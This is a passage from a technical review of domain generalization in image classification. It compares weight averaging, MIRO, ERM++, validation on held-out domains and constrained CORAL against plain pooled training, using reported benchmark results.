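Cha and colleagues attribute the gain to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. They prove that the loss on a test domain is at most the sum of three terms: the worst training loss among nearby weights, half the average divergence between the training domains and the test domain, and an allowance for limited data. But no image in PACS is both a photo and a sketch, so the divergence term equals 1, which is already the largest possible loss. The bound therefore can't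 explain a gain on PACS.

Results from SAM, a method that searches for flat minima directly, are further evidence against this explanation. SAM averages only 64.5 per cent, and combining it with SWAD gives 65.5 per cent, which is worse than SWAD alone.

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a better explanation. Averaging the weights of similar networks has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. For squared error, the expected error of an average of $M$ networks is

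$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\text{bias}^2+\frac1M\,\text{var}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{cov}\Big]+O(\bar\Delta^2).$$

The bias is the error that the networks share on average, the variance is how much their predictions vary from run to run, and the covariance is how much their predictions vary together. The last term is small when the networks' weights are close.

Suppose the variance is 10 and the covariance is 4. Ignoring bias, a single network has an error of 10, and an average of 20 networks has an error of 4.3. If the networks are more alike and the covariance is 8, the average has an error of 8.1. Checkpoints from one run tend to be alike, so Ramé and colleagues average the weights from separate runs, in a method called DiWA. The runs must start from the same pretrained weights and use moderate hyperparameters, or the averaged network may be worse than its members.

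In this analysis, unfamiliar inputs such as sketches increase the variance because the training data contain little information about how to label them. Averaging reduces variance but does not change bias, which increases when a correlation is reversed. On Colored MNIST every run learns to follow colour, so their average does too, and Ramé and colleagues report that weight averaging fails there. They prove the result on variance only for very wide networks under simplifying assumptions, but it agrees with the pattern of gains.

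Their experiments also measure how much of the improvement comes from small changes to the procedure. The first row of the table gives the published DomainBed score, and the last two rows are alternatives to each other.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM in DomainBed | 63.3% |
| ERM, re-run with a narrower hyperparameter search | 64.6% |
| The same, but training the final classifier alone first | 65.6% |
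| The same, with weights averaged along one run | 67.1% |
| The same, with weights averaged over 60 runs (DiWA) | 68.0% |

DiWA beats ERM by 2.4 points under the same conditions, and averaging weights along a single training run provides 1.5 of those points. The 60 runs need not require extra training, because a DomainBed search already trains that many networks and discards most of them.

Every method in the table minimises the pooled loss. An averaged network is another setting of the same weights, so it belongs to the class $F$, whereas an ensemble may not. The minimax theorems therefore apply to the averaged network, but they don't distinguish between the many networks that fit the training data about equally well. Weight averaging is a way of choosing among those networks.

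Domain labels can still make the averaged networks more varied. With art as the unseen style in Office-Home, averaging 60 ERM runs gives 67.7 per cent, while averaging a mixture of runs trained with ERM, CORAL and a method that blends images from different domains gives 69.1 per cent. The 1.4-point difference is only suggestive, because the experiment covers one test domain and has no error bars.

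### Staying close to a pretrained network

Pretraining gives a network features that work on many kinds of image, and training it further on three styles can damage them. Cha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization by Mutual-Information Regularization with Pre-trained Models*, try to prevent this with a method called MIRO. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained network and penalises the new network for moving away from it. In simplified form, the objective is

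$$\hat L_S(f)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k\Big(\log v_k+\frac{(z_k^0-z_k)^2}{v_k}\Big)\Big],$$

where $z_k$ is a feature in the new network, $z_k^0$ is the same feature in the frozen copy, and $v_k$ is a tolerance that the method learns. Moving a feature by 0.5 adds 0.25 to the bracket if the tolerance is 1 and 2.5 if it is 0.1. The logarithm discourages the method from making every tolerance large. In practice the tolerances are smallest in the early layers, so those layers change least.

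The table shows MIRO's average accuracy on the same five datasets. SWAG learned from Instagram pictures and their hashtags. ViT-B is a transformer, and RegNet is a large convolutional network.

| Pretrained network | Pretraining images | ERM | MIRO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.3 million | 64.2% | 65.9% | 1.7 |
| ResNet, CLIP | 400 million | 44.9% | 61.2% | 16.3 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 400 million | 61.1% | 73.7% | 12.6 |
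| RegNet, SWAG | 3.6 billion | 68.0% | 74.1% | 6.1 |

Ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP's ViT-B does worse than fine-tuning a ResNet-50 pretrained on far fewer images, so pooling has evidently destroyed something useful in the pretrained model. MIRO adds a penalty to the pooled loss and easily beats plain pooling in this comparison. However, the penalty doesn't use differences between domains, and it would be the same if all the training images came from one source.

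The large gains also depend on a weak way of running ERM. With the SWAG network, MIRO's lead over ERM shrinks from 6.1 points to 4.1 when both use SWAD. For CLIP's ViT-B, a better pooled recipe reaches about 77 per cent without a penalty, above MIRO's 73.7.

MIRO helps less when the pretraining is less relevant. A stronger penalty hurts an ImageNet network on cartoons and sketches, probably because ImageNet contains few drawings. On the hospital slides of Camelyon17, which look nothing like web photographs, MIRO raised an ImageNet network's accuracy from 94.9 to 95.6 per cent, averaged over the five hospitals, each held out in turn.

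### A better recipe for pooling

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023), the pooled recipe that does so well with CLIP, combines weight averaging with several other improvements and keeps the average loss as the objective. With a ResNet-50 it scores 68.9 per cent, 4.7 points above the ERM score from the SWAD paper. The table shows the results of removing one part at a time.

| Part removed | Average accuracy | Loss in points |
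|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | |
| Averaging weights along the run | 65.9% | 3.0 |
| Better pretrained weights | 67.6% | 1.3 |
| Retraining on all data, including the validation set | 67.7% | 1.2 |
| Updating the network's normalisation statistics | 68.3% | 0.6 |
| Choosing the length of training automatically | 68.4% | 0.5 |
| Training the final classifier alone first | 68.7% | 0.2 |

The original gives an accuracy of 72.3 per cent on PACS without weight averaging, which may make the first loss look larger. That figure is probably a misprint for 82.3, the only value close to it that fits the printed average.

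Teterwak and colleagues report that ERM++ beats every recent specialised method, but this depends on its better pretrained weights. With the standard ImageNet weights that earlier methods used, ERM++ scores 67.6 per cent, slightly below DiWA at 68.0 and the combination of MIRO and SWAD at 68.1. DiWA is also a form of pooling, so only the combination with MIRO uses a different objective, and it leads ERM++ by half a point. Adding MIRO to the full ERM++ recipe also raises the average by half a point, to 69.4.

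The comparison for transformers is less fair because the networks start from different pretrained weights. With a ViT-B, ERM++ scores 78.6 per cent starting from DINOv2, while ERM scores 61.1 starting from CLIP. ERM++ still scores 76.9 when it starts from CLIP, so most of the improvement comes from the training procedure. Part of that improvement comes from updating only the transformer's attention layers, which leaves most of the pretrained weights unchanged and adds 1.6 points with DINOv2.

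Domain labels brought no further gain in the one experiment that made more use of them. Teterwak and colleagues trained a general network on all the training domains, trained a specialist from it for each domain, and averaged the specialists' weights. The averaged network scored about 2 points higher than ERM but 2 points lower than a network made by averaging the general network's weights over the course of its training.

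Small gains from individual parts of these recipes don't always transfer between studies. Training the final classifier before the rest of the network added 1.0 point to ERM in the DiWA experiments and 0.2 points to ERM++. In the MIRO experiments, a version of the same idea scored 0.9 points below ERM. A one-point lead for any new objective deserves similar caution.

### Had the networks already seen the test styles?

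The choice of pretrained weights can matter more than the choice of objective. Teterwak and colleagues compared four sets of weights for the same ResNet-50, and average accuracy on the benchmarks ranged from 62.3 to 68.4 per cent. The set that scored lowest on the benchmarks was more accurate on ImageNet than the set that scored highest, so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to which weights will transfer.

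A more basic problem is that large pretraining collections may already contain the "unseen" domain. If a network was pretrained on millions of drawings from the web, leaving sketches out when training on PACS doesn't make them a new domain. To measure the overlap, Teterwak and colleagues took 200 images from each dataset, found the closest match to each in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images, and checked by eye for duplicates. They used LAION as a substitute for the collections used to train CLIP and DINOv2, so the true overlap may be different.

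The table compares these duplicates with accuracy. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by matching it to the names of the classes. PCAM consists of patches from tissue slides.

| Dataset | Duplicates in LAION | CLIP, no fine-tuning | ERM++ from CLIP | ERM++ from DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Office-Home | 8% | 82.3% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| DomainNet | 7.5% | 57.7% | 61.1% | 59.8% |
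| VLCS | 0% | 82.4% | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| Terra Incognita | 0% | 23.1% | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| FMoW | 0% | 19.7% | 48.2% | 54.8% |
| PCAM | 0% | 55.3% | 93.7% | 95.9% |

On PACS, training on three styles improves CLIP's accuracy on the fourth by only 0.1 points. Comparing objectives on PACS with CLIP therefore mainly measures how well each one preserves what CLIP learned in pretraining. A tie between objectives in this setting is very weak evidence about learning from several domains.

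Duplicate images can't explain most of the improvement, though. ERM++ scores 89.8 per cent on PACS with a ResNet-50, so the move to CLIP gains 6.4 points. If the ResNet-50 misclassifies duplicates as often as other images, classifying every duplicate correctly would add only about 0.9 points. CLIP's training on other images of the same kinds of object in the same styles is a more likely cause.

Pretraining also helps where the search found no duplicates. On Terra Incognita, ERM++ scores 51.2 per cent with a ResNet-50 and 67.4 with DINOv2, though the search's sample of 200 could easily have missed an overlap of 1 per cent. On FMoW's satellite images, it improves from 48.1 to 54.8 per cent with DINOv2 but hardly at all with CLIP. Better features can therefore transfer to unfamiliar material, but not every large pretrained network provides them.

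Pretraining also contributed to recent high scores, including Zhu and colleagues' 98.6 per cent on PACS in 2025 and Napoli and Borin's best result on new phone positions in 2026. None of this contradicts the minimax theorems, which compare algorithms within a single class of models.

### Simpler models, chosen on whole domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales suggest that many specialised methods differ from ERM mainly in how complex a model they produce. Deep networks are a poor test of this idea, because the learning rate, the length of training and much else affect complexity at once. They therefore extracted image features with fixed DINO networks and trained only a linear classifier, with weights $w$, on top. The objective was

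$$\frac Cn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)+\|w\|^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. A small $C$ puts more emphasis on keeping the weights small, which makes the classifier simpler. On all six datasets, which included PACS and Rotated MNIST, the best value of $C$ was smaller for unseen domains than for new images from the training domains. About the same value was best for the average unseen domain and for the worst one.

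In practice, a researcher has to choose $C$ without using data from the test domain. The table compares validation on held-out images with validation on held-out domains, using the larger of two DINO networks. SVIRO is a dataset of car-interior images.

| Dataset | Validation on images | Validation on domains | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 70.6% | 74.3% | +3.7 |
| VLCS | 80.5% | 80.4% | −0.1 |
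| Office-Home | 73.1% | 73.6% | +0.5 |
| SVIRO | 95.3% | 97.2% | +1.9 |
| Terra Incognita | 38.8% | 45.4% | +6.6 |

With the smaller DINO network, validating on domains raised scores by 1.4 to 4.0 points on PACS, SVIRO and Terra Incognita and lowered them by at most 0.2 points on the other two datasets. With the larger network on PACS, validating on domains led to a value of $C$ about 27 times smaller than validating on images did, if the reported logarithms are natural.

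These results contradict DomainBed's finding that validation on images works better. Li, Gouk and Hospedales call their result decisive and blame the disagreement on noisy tuning of deep networks. They overlook a simpler reason: their six datasets don't include Colored MNIST, where holding out a training domain can leave colour predicting the wrong label.

The gains on PACS and Terra Incognita are larger than those of most specialised objectives. They depend on domain labels, because $C$ couldn't have been chosen this way without them, even though the classifier still minimises a pooled loss. Strict pooling, which ignores domains at every stage, is therefore easier to beat than ERM as a training objective.

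The evidence that complexity explains the differences between published methods is weaker. Li, Gouk and Hospedales trained small neural networks on fixed features with eight methods and five random settings of each, and measured complexity from the size of the weights and their distance from the starting point. Accuracy on unseen domains tended to rise and then fall with complexity. Checkpoints from a single ERM run covered a similar range of complexity and accuracy. This fits their hypothesis, but the networks differed in more than complexity. Also, in the larger study by Vedantam and colleagues, a norm of the weights added nothing useful to validation error.

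### Penalties that may not raise the training loss

A penalty may also fail because it makes the model worse on the domains it was trained on. In *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, Sener and Koltun (2023) cite the original WILDS results. CORAL had a smaller accuracy gap than ERM between training and new domains on seven of nine datasets, yet ERM was more accurate on new domains on seven of nine. CORAL's accuracy on the training domains had apparently fallen by more than the gap had narrowed.

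Their remedy is to minimise the penalty only among models that already have the lowest pooled loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \text{Penalty}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\hat L_S(\theta').$$

Any exact solution is also an ERM solution, since ERM does not specify which of several equally good models to choose. Under the constraint, the penalty uses domain labels to break ties between those models.

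Nobody can find the exact minimum for a deep network, so Sener and Koltun limit each update. At step $t$, the update may differ from the gradient of the pooled loss by at most $D/\sqrt t$ on average, for a constant $D$. By step 100, the limit is a tenth of what it was at the start. The penalty therefore influences early training strongly, and the final updates are nearly those of ERM. In practice, for each weight, the algorithm either follows the pooled gradient or takes a step of the same size in the opposite direction.

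The table applies the constraint to CORAL on seven WILDS datasets, with the same measures as before.

| Dataset | Familiar domains: ERM | CORAL | Constrained CORAL | New domains: ERM | CORAL | Constrained CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 47.0 | 43.5 | 48.1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 93.2 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.8 | 18.4 | 28.3 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 |
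| FMoW | 58.3 | 55.0 | 56.0 | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 |
| Amazon | 57.3 | 55.1 | 56.6 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 |
| Py150 | 75.4 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| PovertyMap | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

The constraint improves CORAL on new domains in every dataset. Constrained CORAL beats ERM on five of the seven datasets, although the number given in the paper's text is six. Its lead on Py150 is small but much larger than the noise, while its lead on Camelyon17 is only about two standard errors. Most of the ERM scores are identical to those in WILDS, so ERM may not have had a new hyperparameter search.

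On molecules and computer code, the results fit the explanation well. CORAL did much worse than ERM even on familiar domains, and the constraint recovered most of the loss. Camelyon17 had the largest gain but doesn't fit. Plain CORAL was already more accurate than ERM at the familiar hospitals there, and the constraint raised its accuracy at the new hospital by 15.7 points while barely changing it at the familiar ones.

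Sener and Koltun acknowledge that the remedy makes no sense when doing well on familiar domains conflicts with doing well on new ones. Colored MNIST is such a case, because the constraint would exclude the shape rule, which has a higher training loss than the colour rule. Constrained CORAL scores 52.5 per cent there, against 51.5 for ERM. The method also needs a separate gradient for each domain, which raised the time for one pass through FMoW from 9 minutes to 41.

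Among the recent gains, this is the best evidence that domain labels can improve training itself. Across all seven DomainBed datasets, the constraint raises CORAL's average accuracy from 67.5 to 68.2 per cent, compared with 66.6 for ERM. It also raises VREx from 65.6 to 67.7, though more than half of that gain comes from DomainNet, where VREx's original score was very noisy. But the ERM baseline doesn't use weight averaging. On the five non-digit datasets, constrained CORAL averages about 65.3 per cent, below the 66.9 that SWAD achieves by averaging weights while training on the pooled loss alone.
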